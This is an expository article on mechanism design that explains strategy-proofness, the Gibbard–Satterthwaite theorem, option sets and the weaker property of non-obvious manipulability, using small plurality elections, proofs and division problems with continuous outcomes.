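# Non-obvious manipulability: option sets and a weaker form of strategy-proofness

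## Truthful reporting and the limits of strategy-proofness

In social choice theory and mechanism design, a rule is a function that turns the preferences people report into an outcome, such as the winner of an election, a division of goods or an assignment of children to schools. A rule is strategy-proof if no one can ever gain by reporting falsely. *Obvious manipulations* (Troyan and Morrill, 2020) introduced a weaker property, non-obvious manipulability, which rules out only those profitable misreports whose advantage is apparent from comparing the outcomes a lie can lead to with those the truth can lead to. Economists have looked for weaker properties because a theorem from the 1970s shows that almost no acceptable voting rule is strategy-proof.

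### Rules, profiles and manipulations

Take a finite set $X$ of alternatives and a group of $n$ people. Each person $i$ has a preference $P_i$, which ranks the alternatives from best to worst without ties, and $x \, P_i \, y$ means that $i$ prefers $x$ to $y$. Each person submits a report, which is also a ranking but may differ from the person's preference. A profile $P$ is a list of reports, one for each person, and a rule $f$ selects one alternative $f(P)$ at every profile. On the universal domain, every ranking of the alternatives can occur as a preference. Three alternatives have six rankings, so three people can produce $6^3 = 216$ profiles.

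A small election illustrates these terms. Three voters each rank candidates $a$, $b$ and $c$. The candidate with the most first-place votes wins, and a tie goes to the tied candidate whose letter comes earliest in the alphabet. This is plurality rule with a fixed way of breaking ties. Real plurality ballots name one candidate instead of ranking them all, but the outcome is the same because the rule uses only the top of each ranking.

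Suppose that one voter ranks $c$ first, $b$ second and $a$ last, while one of the other two votes for $a$ and the other for $b$. If she votes truthfully, each candidate gets one vote and $a$ wins the tie-break. If she votes for $b$ instead, $b$ wins with two votes, so she does better by reporting falsely.

A misreport of this sort is a manipulation. Write $P_{-i}$ for the reports of everyone except person $i$. A report $P'_i$ is a manipulation for a person with true preference $P_i$ if there is at least one $P_{-i}$ such that

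$$f(P'_i, P_{-i}) \; P_i \; f(P_i, P_{-i}).$$

The left side is the outcome of the lie and the right side is the outcome of the truth, with the other reports held fixed. The lie counts as a manipulation if the comparison holds for a single $P_{-i}$, however unlikely that $P_{-i}$ is and however badly the lie would turn out against other reports. A rule is strategy-proof if nobody has a manipulation, whatever their preference, so the truth is at least as good as any lie no matter what the others report.

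"Manipulation" here is a technical term for strategically misreporting one's preferences, as in the handbook chapter *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, and carries no accusation. Older writers did see a moral question in it. When critics pointed out that voters could game the ranking-based count that Borda had proposed to the French Academy of Science in 1770, he replied, "My scheme is only intended for honest men". Dowding and van Hees (2006) retell this story in *In Praise of Manipulation*, but they think the charge of dishonesty is often mistaken. The voter in the small election votes for $b$ because she wants $b$ to win, and $b$ is the best outcome she can bring about. They liken such a voter to someone who prefers champagne but buys beer because she cannot afford champagne.

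There are still practical reasons to want strategy-proofness. If the truth is always a best report, voters need not spend effort finding out how others will vote, and the better informed have no advantage. Mark Satterthwaite, one of the two people who proved the theorem below, made arguments of this kind in his doctoral thesis. Dowding and van Hees accept that manipulation can make a decision less transparent, but they blame unequal information. They also see a benefit, because people who hope to vote strategically have a reason to learn how the procedure works and what their fellow citizens want. Most papers take truthful reporting as the goal without discussing this debate.

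A rule is efficient if its outcome can never be changed to benefit someone without harming someone else. Plurality is efficient when people vote truthfully, because the winner has at least one first-place vote and the voter who cast it would be worse off with any other outcome. A rule is dictatorial if one person's first choice wins at every profile. Dictatorships are efficient. They are also strategy-proof, because the dictator already gets the best outcome by reporting truthfully and nobody else's report makes any difference.

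### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson suggested in 1961 that probably no voting procedure could make strategic voting pointless in every case. The philosopher Allan Gibbard confirmed this in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973) for all significant systems in which chance plays no role, and Satterthwaite published an independent proof in 1975. In its usual form the theorem concerns onto rules, meaning rules under which each alternative wins at some profile:

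*With three or more alternatives on the universal domain, every onto and strategy-proof rule is dictatorial.*

In the small election, any alternative to plurality with alphabetical tie-breaking would therefore also have a profile at which some voter gains by lying, unless it let one voter decide every outcome or prevented one of the candidates from ever winning. Endriss notes in *Vote Manipulation in the Presence of Multiple Sincere Ballots* that restricting ballots to a single name limits the ways in which a voter can strategise, but that the theorem still applies.

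Each condition in the statement matters. With only two alternatives, majority voting among an odd number of people is strategy-proof and has no dictator, because voting for the alternative one likes less can only help it win. Majority voting also shows why the rule must be onto. Suppose the three voters ignore $c$ and hold a majority vote between $a$ and $b$. No one can gain by lying, and no one is a dictator, but $c$ loses even when all three voters rank it first.

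A third exception is to let chance help decide the winner. For example, one could draw a ballot at random and elect the candidate at the top of it. A voter's ballot then matters only if it is drawn, so she wants her true favourite at the top. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, proved that every strategy-proof scheme of this kind is a lottery over simpler schemes, in each of which either only one person's ballot counts or only two fixed alternatives can win. If there are at least three candidates and the scheme must never elect one whom everybody ranks below some other candidate, only lotteries over dictatorships remain, such as drawing a ballot at random. Gibbard regarded such schemes as grossly defective ways of making a community's decisions.

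The theorem does not address how often manipulation succeeds. By Gibbard's definition, a scheme is manipulable if there is even one conceivable case in which someone gains by misreporting. A rule with one vulnerable profile among millions therefore fails the test, as does a rule under which lying helps half the time. Vlek (2009), in *Allan Gibbard*, a set of lecture slides on the 1973 paper, notes that people will not always be in a position to manipulate, but nothing guarantees that they never are. More importantly for what follows, Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026), in *Obvious group manipulations in voting*, observe that the theorem does not distinguish a deviation that is easy to recognise from one that works only for a voter with detailed information about the others.

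### Two ways out

One response to the theorem is to drop its assumption of a universal domain. The best-known restriction, to single-peaked preferences, applies when the alternatives lie along a line, as tax rates or possible sites for a bus stop on a road do. A preference is single-peaked if it has one ideal point and alternatives get worse as one moves away from that point in either direction. With the candidates in the order $a$, $b$, $c$, four of the six rankings are single-peaked. The other two rank $b$ last, which a single-peaked preference cannot do because $b$ lies between $a$ and $c$.

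If all preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, choosing the median of the reported ideal points is strategy-proof. A voter whose ideal point lies to the right of the median can't gain by misreporting it. Reporting another point to the right changes nothing, since the median depends only on how many reports lie on each side of it. Reporting a point to the left can only move the median left, away from her ideal. The same reasoning applies in reverse to voters on the left, and a voter whose ideal point is the median already has what she wants.

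In the small election, the median rule takes the three first choices $a$, $b$ and $c$ and elects $b$. The voter who ranks $c$ first therefore gets $b$ by reporting truthfully, whereas under plurality she could get it only by lying.

The median rule belongs to a larger family of strategy-proof rules. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 which rules that use only first choices are strategy-proof for single-peaked preferences, as Arribillaga and Bonifacio (2022) recount in *Obvious manipulations of tops-only voting rules*. But this guarantee holds only if preferences are single-peaked, which the designer of a rule often cannot ensure. If the same voter ranks $c$ first, $a$ second and $b$ last, the median of the truthful reports is still $b$, now her worst outcome. She could make $a$ win by reporting it as her ideal.

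The other response allows every preference but weakens strategy-proofness. There are many ways to do this, and according to Arribillaga and Bonifacio, they share the idea that opportunities to manipulate may be everywhere, yet people may not notice them because they know too little about what others will do or have limited ability to reason. A weaker condition of this kind has to specify what a would-be manipulator knows.

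### What a manipulator has to know

Strategy-proofness protects against a voter who knows all the other reports, although its definition does not mention knowledge. The definition compares lying with telling the truth separately for each possible list of the other reports, as a voter could if she had seen all the other ballots before filling in her own. *The Geometry of Manipulation*, a paper on a quantitative version of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, defines manipulability through a voter who knows the others' rankings. The requirement is attractive because a rule that is safe against such a voter is safe against everyone who knows less. Ikeda (2026), in *Worst-case Strategy-proofness*, argues that the requirement is excessive because real voters typically have no such information.

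A manipulator needs a lot of information to be sure of success. Dowding and van Hees say she must know her own preferences, the preferences of all the other voters and the technical workings of the voting procedure, and they call these conditions quite stringent in the real world. Their example is the American presidential election of 2000, which has the same structure as the small election. Some supporters of Ralph Nader, who preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush, voted for Gore because they thought Nader could not win. In an electorate of millions, a single switched vote would almost certainly not have changed the result, so by the strict definition these voters did not manipulate the election. To make this a case of manipulation, Dowding and van Hees have to imagine a Nader supporter who knows that her one vote would swing the result from Bush to Gore.

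The actual Nader supporters had beliefs about who stood a chance, but not knowledge. Ikeda points out that opinion polls and prediction markets supply such beliefs. In large political elections, most voters probably have partial information.

Now suppose that the voter in the small election knows her own ranking and how the votes are counted, but nothing about the other two ballots. Voting for $b$ helps her if the others split between $a$ and $b$, but with some other pairs of ballots it would prevent $c$ from winning. If she had probabilities for the different cases, she could weigh the possible gain against the possible loss. Without them, the existence of a favourable case alone gives her no reason to prefer the lie. Under the definition of strategy-proofness, her vote for $b$ still counts against the rule, exactly as if she had seen the other ballots.

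Behaviour in actual markets suggests that the difference matters. Archbold, de Keijzer and Ventre (2022) point to uniform-price auctions, in which all winners pay the same price per unit. Governments use variants of these auctions to sell bonds, and search engines use them to sell advertising slots. There is little evidence that bidders cheat in them. Researchers do find that people misreport under the Boston mechanism, which assigns children to schools, and shade their bids in pay-as-bid auctions, where each winner pays her own bid. None of these mechanisms is strategy-proof, so strategy-proofness cannot explain why people lie under some of them and hardly at all under others. The markets also differ in other ways, such as who takes part and how much is at stake, so the contrast alone does not prove that ease of recognition is the cause.

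Troyan and Morrill start from the view that some mechanisms are more obviously manipulable than others, and they set out to define the difference. They ask which manipulations a person can recognise if she knows which outcomes each of her possible reports could lead to but knows nothing about what others will report.

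## Option sets, or the outcomes a report leaves open

The outcomes that a report can lead to form its option set. For a rule $f$ and a report $P_i$, this is the set

$$O(P_i) = \{\, f(P_i, P_{-i}) : P_{-i} \text{ is any list of reports by the others} \,\}.$$

An alternative belongs to the option set $O(P_i)$ if at least one list $P_{-i}$ of the others' reports produces it when person $i$ reports $P_i$. It counts once, however many lists produce it. If $P_i$ is the person's true preference, $O(P_i)$ is her truthful option set.

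### Computing an option set

In the plurality election with three voters, candidates $a$, $b$ and $c$, and alphabetical tie-breaking, each voter faces $6^2 = 36$ possible pairs of rankings from the other two. If the other two both rank $a$ first, then $a$ wins whatever she reports, and the same holds for $b$ and for $c$. Each of her reports therefore has the option set $\{a, b, c\}$, even though her vote can change the winner when the other two disagree.

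With two voters the sets differ, because every disagreement is now a tie, which the earlier letter wins.

| | Voter 2 votes $a$ | Voter 2 votes $b$ | Voter 2 votes $c$ | Option set of voter 1's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 votes $a$ | $a$ | $a$ | $a$ | $\{a\}$ |
| Voter 1 votes $b$ | $a$ | $b$ | $b$ | $\{a, b\}$ |
| Voter 1 votes $c$ | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $\{a, b, c\}$ |

A vote for $a$ settles the election, a vote for $b$ rules out $c$, and a vote for $c$ leaves the outcome to voter 2.

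One can sometimes work out a rule's option sets without a table. Arribillaga and Bonifacio give the example of a status quo rule, which keeps an existing arrangement $a$ unless all voters name the same other alternative. A voter who names $x$ leaves only $a$ and $x$ open, because no other alternative can then be unanimous. A voter who names $a$ leaves only $a$ open. This holds for any number of voters and alternatives.

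### Origins

Weymark (2004), in *Strategy-Proofness and the Tops-Only Property*, traces the option-set method to Laffond's 1980 doctoral thesis, a 1981 article by Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein, and a 1983 article by Salvador Barberà. Later authors usually cite *Strategy-proof voting schemes with continuous preferences* instead, in which Barberà and Peleg (1990) used option sets to prove a version of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Weymark considers that paper largely responsible for the revival of interest in strategy-proof social choice over the following decade and a half.

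In the work on obvious manipulation, by contrast, Arribillaga and Bonifacio call the 1990 paper the first to use option sets in preference aggregation, and they repeat this in *Not obviously manipulable allotment rules* (2024). They may have specified "preference aggregation" to exclude Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein, who studied mechanisms for allocating goods. But the phrase can hardly exclude Barberà's 1983 article, which proves the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, so Weymark's earlier date seems more accurate.

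*Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (2022) calls an option set a "menu" and cites work by Hammond from 1979, in which similar sets "decentralize" a mechanism.

### A proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Option sets began as a tool for proving theorems about strategy-proofness. For example, let $f$ be an onto and strategy-proof rule on the universal domain, with two voters and at least three alternatives. We can use option sets to prove that one of the voters is a dictator.

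We first show that if both voters rank $x$ first, $x$ wins. Since $f$ is onto, $x$ wins at some profile $(Q_1, Q_2)$. Replace $Q_1$ by any ranking $P_1$ with $x$ at the top. If $x$ no longer won, voter 1 with true preference $P_1$ could report $Q_1$ and get her favourite, which would violate strategy-proofness. By the same reasoning, $x$ still wins when we then replace $Q_2$ by any ranking $P_2$ with $x$ at the top.

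Suppose voter 1 has reported $P_1$, with $x$ at the top. Voter 2 can bring about any alternative in $O(P_1)$, and no other, by choosing her own report. If a truthful report gave her anything but her favourite in that set, she could gain by lying. A strategy-proof rule must therefore choose the member of $O(P_1)$ that voter 2 ranks highest. The set must contain $x$, because $x$ wins if voter 2 also ranks it first.

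Voter 1's lower rankings have no effect on the set. Let $P_1$ and $P'_1$ both rank $x$ first, and suppose that some $y$ is in $O(P_1)$ but not in $O(P'_1)$. Suppose also that voter 2 ranks $y$ first and $x$ second. Voter 2 gets $y$ against $P_1$, but she can't have $y$ against $P'_1$, so she gets $x$. If voter 1's true preference is $P_1$, voter 1 then gets $y$ by telling the truth and her favourite, $x$, by reporting $P'_1$. This contradicts strategy-proofness, so $O(P_1)$ and $O(P'_1)$ are equal. The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that the set voter 2 leaves open to voter 1 depends only on voter 2's first choice.

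It follows that $O(P_1)$ is either $\{x\}$ or the whole of $X$. Suppose instead that it contains $x$ and another alternative $y$ but lacks some $z$. Consider two rankings for voter 2, one that begins $z, y$ and one that begins $z, x$. Since $z$ is unavailable, $y$ wins under the first and $x$ wins under the second. Both rankings have $z$ at the top, so they leave voter 1 the same set of outcomes to choose from, and that set contains $x$. When voter 2 reports the first ranking, voter 1 therefore gets $y$ by reporting truthfully but could get $x$ with some other report, so again a voter gains by lying.

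The last step shows that a strategy-proof rule cannot let some of voter 1's reports leave only her first choice while others leave all of $X$. Suppose that reports with $x$ at the top leave only $\{x\}$, while reports with $y$ at the top leave all of $X$. Let voter 1's true ranking put $y$ first, $x$ second and a third alternative $z$ below them, and let voter 2 rank $z$ first. If voter 1 is truthful, voter 2 chooses from all of $X$ and $z$ wins. If voter 1 instead puts $x$ at the top, $x$ wins, which she prefers, so the rule is not strategy-proof. Therefore either every report by voter 1 leaves only her first choice and she is the dictator, or every report leaves all of $X$ and voter 2 is the dictator.

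The plurality table shows a rule that breaks this pattern. Voter 1's vote for $b$ leaves $\{a, b\}$, which contains more than voter 1's first choice but not every candidate. Voter 2 can then manipulate if she ranks the missing candidate $c$ first, $a$ second and $b$ last. She gets $b$ if she votes truthfully for $c$, but she can get $a$, which she prefers, by voting for $a$.

The last step of the proof needs a third alternative to serve as $z$, and the theorem is false with only two. Suppose two voters choose between $a$ and $b$, and $b$ wins only if both vote for it. Voter 1's vote for $a$ leaves $\{a\}$ and a vote for $b$ leaves $\{a, b\}$, so voter 1 decides the outcome with the first report and lets voter 2 decide with the second. Yet neither voter can gain by lying, and neither is a dictator.

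Demuynck (2026), in *Lecture 2*, proves the two-voter case without option sets, following a proof that Sen published in 2001. The proof first shows that the winner is always one of the two voters' first choices, then checks seven cases to show that it is always the same voter's first choice. The option-set proof replaces these cases with a claim about the shape of a single set.

Demuynck's proof and *The proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem revisited* (Svensson and Reffgen, 2014) both use induction to extend the theorem from two voters to any number. Demuynck assumes the theorem holds for $n-1$ voters and starts with a strategy-proof rule for $n$. Requiring voters 1 and 2 to submit identical reports makes them act as a single voter, which gives a rule for $n-1$ voters. This rule is still strategy-proof because, if the pair moves from the truth to a lie one member at a time, neither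 move can improve the outcome by their shared preference.

By assumption, this smaller rule has a dictator. If the dictator is one of the other voters, she is also a dictator in the full rule. If it is the merged pair, fix the reports of voters 3 to $n$. Voters 1 and 2 then face a two-voter rule, and one of them dictates. The others' reports cannot affect which one. Suppose that voter $k$ could change the dictator from voter 1 to voter 2 by changing her report. Since her two reports differ, there are alternatives $a$ and $b$ such that she ranks $a$ above $b$ in the original report and $b$ above $a$ in the new one. Let voter 1 rank $b$ first and voter 2 rank $a$ first. The change then moves the outcome from $b$ to $a$, which voter $k$ prefers under her original ranking, so it is a manipulation.

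### Continuous preferences

Now suppose that the alternatives are budgets for a public park, which can be any amount up to a million euros. It is natural to assume that a small change in the budget makes only a small difference to how much a person likes it. Formally, a preference is continuous if, for every $x$, the set of alternatives at least as good as $x$ and the set of alternatives no better than $x$ are both closed. A closed set contains every point that its members come arbitrarily close to.

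Barberà and Peleg proved that if a rule is defined for all continuous preferences and more than two alternatives can win, it is either dictatorial or manipulable. This does not follow from the theorem of the 1970s, since a rule that is manipulable on the universal domain might be strategy-proof on a smaller one, as the median rule is. The older theorem does not follow from theirs either. The two coincide only when the number of alternatives is finite, because every preference is then continuous.

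Proofs that move single alternatives up and down a ranking do not work in this setting. In Demuynck's notes, a typical step lifts $b$ to second place and leaves the rest of the order unchanged. If $b$ is a budget of 500,000 euros, a budget one cent higher, or even closer, would then stay far down the list. Continuity rules out such a jump. The two-voter argument above has the same problem, because it gives voter 2 a ranking with $y$ first and $x$ second.

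Barberà and Peleg replaced such a ranking with a preference that has two peaks. In Weymark's explanation, the higher peak is at $y$, outside the option set, and the lower one is at $x$, inside it. The voter prefers budgets very close to $y$ to $x$, so the construction works only if those budgets are also outside the option set. Strategy-proofness ensures this because it forces option sets to be closed. If the available outcomes came ever closer to $y$ without reaching it, a voter whose ideal was $y$ could always get closer to it with some other report than by telling the truth. Since the set is closed, there is a gap around $y$ in which the two-peaked preference can fall from its higher peak before it rises again towards $x$.

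The rest of the argument is much the same as before, and each option set again contains either a single alternative or every alternative that can win. Continuous preferences allow ties, so Barberà and Peleg first proved that a dictator exists when each voter has a unique best alternative.

*Strategy-proof allocation mechanisms for economies with public goods* (Moreno and Moscoso, 2010) extends the theorem to economies with both public and private goods. If a strategy-proof mechanism can produce at least three bundles of public goods, one person always gets the best outcome available for herself. The result does not apply to economies with only private goods, where strategy-proof mechanisms without a dictator exist.

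Option sets of intermediate size survive when preferences must be single-peaked, because the preference needed to rule them out has two peaks. Weymark proves that if the alternatives that can win form an interval, then every option set under a strategy-proof rule is a closed interval. In the two-voter plurality table, the option sets are $\{a\}$, $\{a, b\}$ and $\{a, b, c\}$, which are all intervals when the candidates are ordered $a$, $b$, $c$. The rule picks the leftmost of the two voters' first choices and is strategy-proof for single-peaked preferences. The voter who could manipulate it ranked $c$ first and $b$ last, which no single-peaked preference does.

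Weymark uses the intervals to show that such rules are tops-only, meaning they use only each voter's first choice. Two single-peaked preferences with the same ideal point have the same best point in any closed interval, which is the ideal point if it lies inside and the nearer end otherwise. A voter therefore gets the same outcome from either report.

### Two readings of the same set

In the two-voter proof, $O(P_1)$ told us what voter 2 could obtain once voter 1 had reported. In the older literature this is the usual way to read an option set. One asks what the others' reports leave open to me. With the others' reports held fixed, my menu is

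$$M_i(P_{-i}) = \{\, f(P'_i, P_{-i}) : P'_i \text{ is any report of mine} \,\}.$$

Barberà's lecture slides, *Strategy-proof rules for the choice of multiattribute alternatives*, use menus to restate strategy-proofness. A rule is strategy-proof if and only if its outcome at every profile is each person's favourite on her menu. For matching mechanisms, which assign applicants to institutions such as schools, *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* credits the same result to Hammond and recommends it for explaining mechanisms to participants. An applicant has no reason to lie once she learns that her report cannot change her menu and that telling the truth gets her the best item on it.

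Auction theorists use menus with prices. In *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (2024), a bidder's menu lists a price for every bundle of items she could win, given the other bidders' valuations. If truthful bidding is always best, the price of a bundle cannot depend on her own valuation, since she would otherwise report whichever valuation made it cheapest. Auction theorists call this the taxation principle. Researchers also still use menus for division problems. *Individual incentives and uniform gains under symmetric constraints* (2026) studies the shares a person can attain while the others' complete reports stay fixed.

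In the work on obvious manipulation, the option set instead consists of the outcomes that my own report leaves open when the others may do anything. Arribillaga and Bonifacio accordingly speak of the option set "left open by" a person's preference. Both this set and a menu fit Weymark's definition, which fixes the reports of any group and collects the outcomes that everyone else can bring about. The result is my menu if the group is everybody except me, and the option set of my report if the group is me alone. With two voters, the option set of voter 1's report is therefore voter 2's menu.

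A person chooses from her menu, so an extra item can't hurt her if she chooses well. But other people's reports determine which outcome in her option set she gets, and an extra outcome may be the one she fears most. There are also fewer option sets than menus to consider. In the election with three voters, each voter has one menu for each of the 36 pairs of rankings the others might submit, but only six option sets, one for each ranking of her own.

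Using fewer sets loses information that strategy-proofness depends on. Strategy-proofness compares the outcomes of the truth and a lie against the same reports by the others, and a menu keeps those outcomes together. An option set pools the outcomes from all the reports the others might make, so the option sets of the truth and of a lie don't show which outcomes arise from the same reports by the others.

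A two-candidate example shows how much this can hide. Three voters, one of whom prefers $a$, choose between $a$ and $b$, either by majority voting or by a perverse rule that elects the candidate with fewer votes.

| The other two votes | Majority, she votes $a$ | Majority, she votes $b$ | Fewest votes, she votes $a$ | Fewest votes, she votes $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both for $a$ | $a$ | $a$ | $b$ | $b$ |
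| one each | $a$ | $b$ | $b$ | $a$ |
| both for $b$ | $b$ | $b$ | $a$ | $a$ |

A vote for $b$ can hurt her but never help her under majority voting, and the reverse holds under the perverse rule. But all four columns contain both candidates, so every option set is $\{a, b\}$. Troyan and Morrill's test for obvious manipulations compares the best and worst members of two option sets, so it gives the same result for both rules.

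Arribillaga and Bonifacio give one reason to accept this loss, which is that someone who knows little about the other reports can't tell whether a lie will help or backfire. That reason doesn't apply to the perverse rule, under which voting for $b$ is at least as good in every row. A voter who works through the three rows can see this without knowing which row she is in. She would miss it only if she didn't know how the rule turns votes into outcomes or didn't compare the outcomes row by row.

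## The test for an obvious manipulation

Troyan and Morrill's test uses only two members of each option set, the worst and the best. For a finite set $Y$ of alternatives, write $W(P_i, Y)$ for the member of $Y$ that comes lowest in the ranking $P_i$ and $B(P_i, Y)$ for the one that comes highest. Troyan and Morrill, whose paper appeared in the *Journal of Economic Theory*, compared minimum and maximum utilities, and Arribillaga and Bonifacio express the same definition with option sets. A manipulation $P'_i$ is obvious for a person with true preference $P_i$ if

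$$W(P_i, O(P'_i)) \; P_i \; W(P_i, O(P_i)) \quad \text{or} \quad B(P_i, O(P'_i)) \; P_i \; B(P_i, O(P_i)).$$

The left condition holds if the worst outcome of the lie is better than the worst outcome of the truth, and the right condition is the same for the best outcomes. In both, the person judges outcomes by her true preference $P_i$. Her false report $P'_i$ only determines which outcomes remain possible.

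A rule is not obviously manipulable (NOM) if nobody has an obvious manipulation, whatever their preference. NOM requires both that no lie improves the worst case (NOM-worst) and that no lie improves the best case (NOM-best).

The definition applies only to manipulations, meaning lies that help the agent at least once. Ikeda notes that one can drop this restriction, because a lie that never helps cannot satisfy either condition. Suppose that a lie improves the worst case, and take a list $P_{-i}$ against which the truth produces its worst outcome. Against the same list, the lie produces something at least as good as its own worst outcome, which is better than what the truth produces. Now suppose that a lie improves the best case, and take a list against which it produces its best outcome. That outcome is better than every truthful outcome, including the one the truth produces against this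 list.

In Ikeda's description, NOM makes the truth both a maximin strategy, which has the best worst case, and a maximax strategy, which has the best best case. Neither a complete pessimist nor a complete optimist then has a reason to lie. The same is true of people in between. Suppose someone with utility function $u$ scores each report by

$$\alpha \min u + (1-\alpha) \max u,$$

where the minimum and maximum run over the report's option set and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Under a NOM rule, both terms are at least as large for the truth as for any lie, so the truth has the highest score for every $\alpha$.

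A lie may improve either the worst case or the best case and leave the other unchanged. *Contractual Structure and Obvious Manipulation in Many-to-Many Matching* (2026) has an example of each, from markets in which participants may sign contracts with several partners. In one, lying improves a participant's worst outcome from no contract to a contract $w$, and her best outcome is $w$ either way. In the other, lying improves a participant's best outcome from a contract $v$ to a contract $w$, and her worst outcome is no contract either way.

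### Two elections

We apply the test to the plurality election with three voters and alphabetical tie-breaking. The voter who ranks $c$ first, $b$ second and $a$ last is considering a vote for $b$. The order of the other two votes makes no difference, so there are six cases.

| The other two votes | She votes $c$ (truth) | She votes $b$ (lie) | Effect of the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, $a$ | $a$ | $a$ | none |
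| $a$, $b$ | $a$ | $b$ | better |
| $b$, $b$ | $b$ | $b$ | none |
| $b$, $c$ | $c$ | $b$ | worse |
| $a$, $c$ | $c$ | $a$ | worse |
| $c$, $c$ | $c$ | $c$ | none |

The lie helps in one case and hurts in two. The others could submit 36 pairs of full rankings, and the lie helps against 8 of them, hurts against 16 and makes no difference against 12. All three candidates appear in both middle columns. Her worst outcome is therefore $a$ and her best is $c$ whether or not she lies, so the manipulation is not obvious.

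The only other manipulation in this election is available to a voter who ranks $b$ first, $c$ second and $a$ last. If the others vote for $a$ and $c$, she can prevent $a$ from winning by voting for $c$. Both manipulations are available only to voters who rank $a$, the candidate favoured by the tie-break, last. Any of the three candidates can still win whatever a voter reports, so neither manipulation is obvious and the rule satisfies NOM.

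The result changes if there are only two voters. Suppose voter 1 ranks $c$ first, $a$ second and $b$ last. If she votes truthfully for $c$, the possible outcomes are $\{a, b, c\}$, so she may end up with $b$. If she votes for $a$, the only possible outcome is $a$. This manipulation is obvious because she prefers its worst outcome, $a$, to the worst outcome of voting truthfully, $b$. It is the only manipulation a voter has in this election.

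The lie may be unwise. It helps her if voter 2 votes for $b$, but she loses her favourite if voter 2 votes for $c$. If she thought a vote for $c$ more likely, she would probably do better to tell the truth. A manipulation is "obvious" here if lying has a better worst case or a better best case than telling the truth, even if the lie often backfires.

With three voters such a lie is impossible, because no single vote can protect a voter from her worst outcome.

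### Comparing outcome by outcome

In some problems the set of possible outcomes is infinite, and an option set may then have no worst member. Arribillaga and Bonifacio met this difficulty when they studied how to divide a fixed amount of a good, such as water, that people can share in any proportions. They call a manipulation $P'_i$ obvious if

$$\text{for each } x' \in O(P'_i) \text{ there is an } x \in O(P_i) \text{ such that } x' \; P_i \; x.$$

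In words, every outcome $x'$ of the lie is strictly better than some outcome $x$ of the truth, where $x$ may depend on $x'$. *Non-obvious manipulability in division problems with general preferences* (Arribillaga and Bonifacio, 2025) uses the same condition for a wider range of preferences. It leaves out the best-case half because, in its division problems, an efficient rule already gives a truthful person her ideal share in the best case.

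If both option sets have a worst member, this condition is equivalent to the worst-case half of Troyan and Morrill's definition. Let $w$ be the worst outcome of telling the truth and $w'$ the worst outcome of the lie.

Suppose first that every outcome of the lie is better than some truthful outcome. Then $w'$ is better than some truthful outcome $x$. Since $w$ is no better than $x$, $w$ is also worse than $w'$, so the lie improves the worst case.

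Now suppose $w'$ is better than $w$. Every outcome of the lie is at least as good as $w'$ and therefore better than $w$, so we can use $w$ as the $x$ in the condition for every $x'$. This completes the proof, which also works if several outcomes tie for worst.

The elections illustrate the condition. With two voters, the lie leads only to $a$, which the voter prefers to the truthful outcome $b$. With three voters, the lie can lead to $a$, which is the voter's last choice and therefore no better than any truthful outcome.

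To show that a lie fails the condition, it is enough to find one outcome like this. Write $x \, R_i \, y$ if person $i$ finds $x$ at least as good as $y$. The negation of the condition is

$$\text{there is an } x' \in O(P'_i) \text{ such that } x \; R_i \; x' \text{ for every } x \in O(P_i).$$

The lie can then lead to an outcome that is no better than anything the truth can lead to.

The best-case half has a mirror image of the condition, in which the lie and the truth exchange places:

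$$\text{for each } x \in O(P_i) \text{ there is an } x' \in O(P'_i) \text{ such that } x' \; P_i \; x.$$

One condition is that for every outcome the truth could bring, the lie could bring a better one. If both option sets have a best member, this condition is equivalent to the best-case half, by the same proof with the ranking reversed. It fails exactly when some truthful outcome is at least as good as every outcome of the lie.

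### When there is no worst outcome

Suppose a person receives some amount of a good, prefers more to less, and could get any amount in $(0, 1]$ by reporting truthfully. This set has no smallest member because it excludes 0. If a lie has the same option set, someone who compares option sets cannot distinguish the two reports. But every amount $x'$ that the lie could bring is better than $x'/2$, which the truth could bring, so the outcome-by-outcome condition holds.

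The truth satisfies this condition even when compared with itself. Honesty would count as an obvious manipulation if the definition did not also require the lie to be a manipulation. That requirement is redundant when the set of outcomes is finite, but it is essential here.

It does not remove the problem entirely. Suppose that person 2 reports a number $t$ in $(0, 1]$ and that person 1 receives $t$ if she is truthful. A certain lie gives her the same amounts, except that she receives $\tfrac12$ when $t = \tfrac14$ and $\tfrac14$ when $t = \tfrac12$. The lie is a manipulation because it helps her when $t = \tfrac14$, so the definition classifies it as obvious, even though the lie and the truth have the same option set.

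One remedy is to change the order of the quantifiers. For a single voter, the worst-case condition that Arribillaga and colleagues use in their work on coalitions is

$$\text{there is an } x \in O(P_i) \text{ such that } x' \; P_i \; x \text{ for every } x' \in O(P'_i).$$

Here a single truthful outcome $x$ has to be worse than everything the lie can lead to. With finitely many alternatives, as in the paper, the order of the quantifiers makes no difference, because the worst truthful outcome can always serve as $x$. The order matters if the truth and the lie can each lead to any amount in $(0, 1]$. No positive amount is smaller than every positive amount, so the lie is not obvious.

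Another remedy is to compare infima. The infimum of a set of numbers is the largest number that no member of the set falls below, and it need not belong to the set. If the truth and the lie both give the set $(0, 1]$, both infima are 0, so the lie does not improve on the truth.

These two remedies can also disagree. Suppose the truth could bring any amount in $[0, 1]$ and the lie any amount in $(0, 1]$. The truthful outcome 0 is worse than everything the lie could bring, so the lie is an obvious manipulation by both the condition with a single $x$ and the outcome-by-outcome condition. But both infima are 0, so comparing them shows no improvement.

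| Truthful option set | Option set of the lie | Outcome by outcome | One $x$ for every $x'$ | Infima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 1]$ | $(0, 1]$ | obvious | not obvious | not obvious |
| $[0, 1]$ | $(0, 1]$ | obvious | obvious | not obvious |
| $(0, 1]$ | $[0, 1]$ | not obvious | not obvious | not obvious |

The table assumes that the lie is a manipulation. When outcomes are amounts and more is better, the three versions can disagree only if the two infima are equal. If the lie has the higher infimum, some truthful outcome is worse than every outcome of the lie, so the lie is obvious under all three versions. If the lie has the lower infimum, some outcome of the lie is worse than every truthful outcome, so the lie is not obvious under any of them.

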